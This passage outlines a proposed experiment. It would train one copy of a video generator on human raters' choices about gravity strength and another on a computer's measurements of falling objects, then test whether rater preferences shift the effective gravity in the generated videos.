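The experiment would not be hard to run. A team could collect raters' choices between clips that differ only in the strength of gravity, then train one copy of a generator on those choices and another on choices a computer makes by measuring how objects fall. The team would then compare the effective gravity in the two copies' videos. The result would be easiest to interpret if objects already fell correctly in the original generator's videos, because any consistent shift in the first copy but not the second would have come from the raters.
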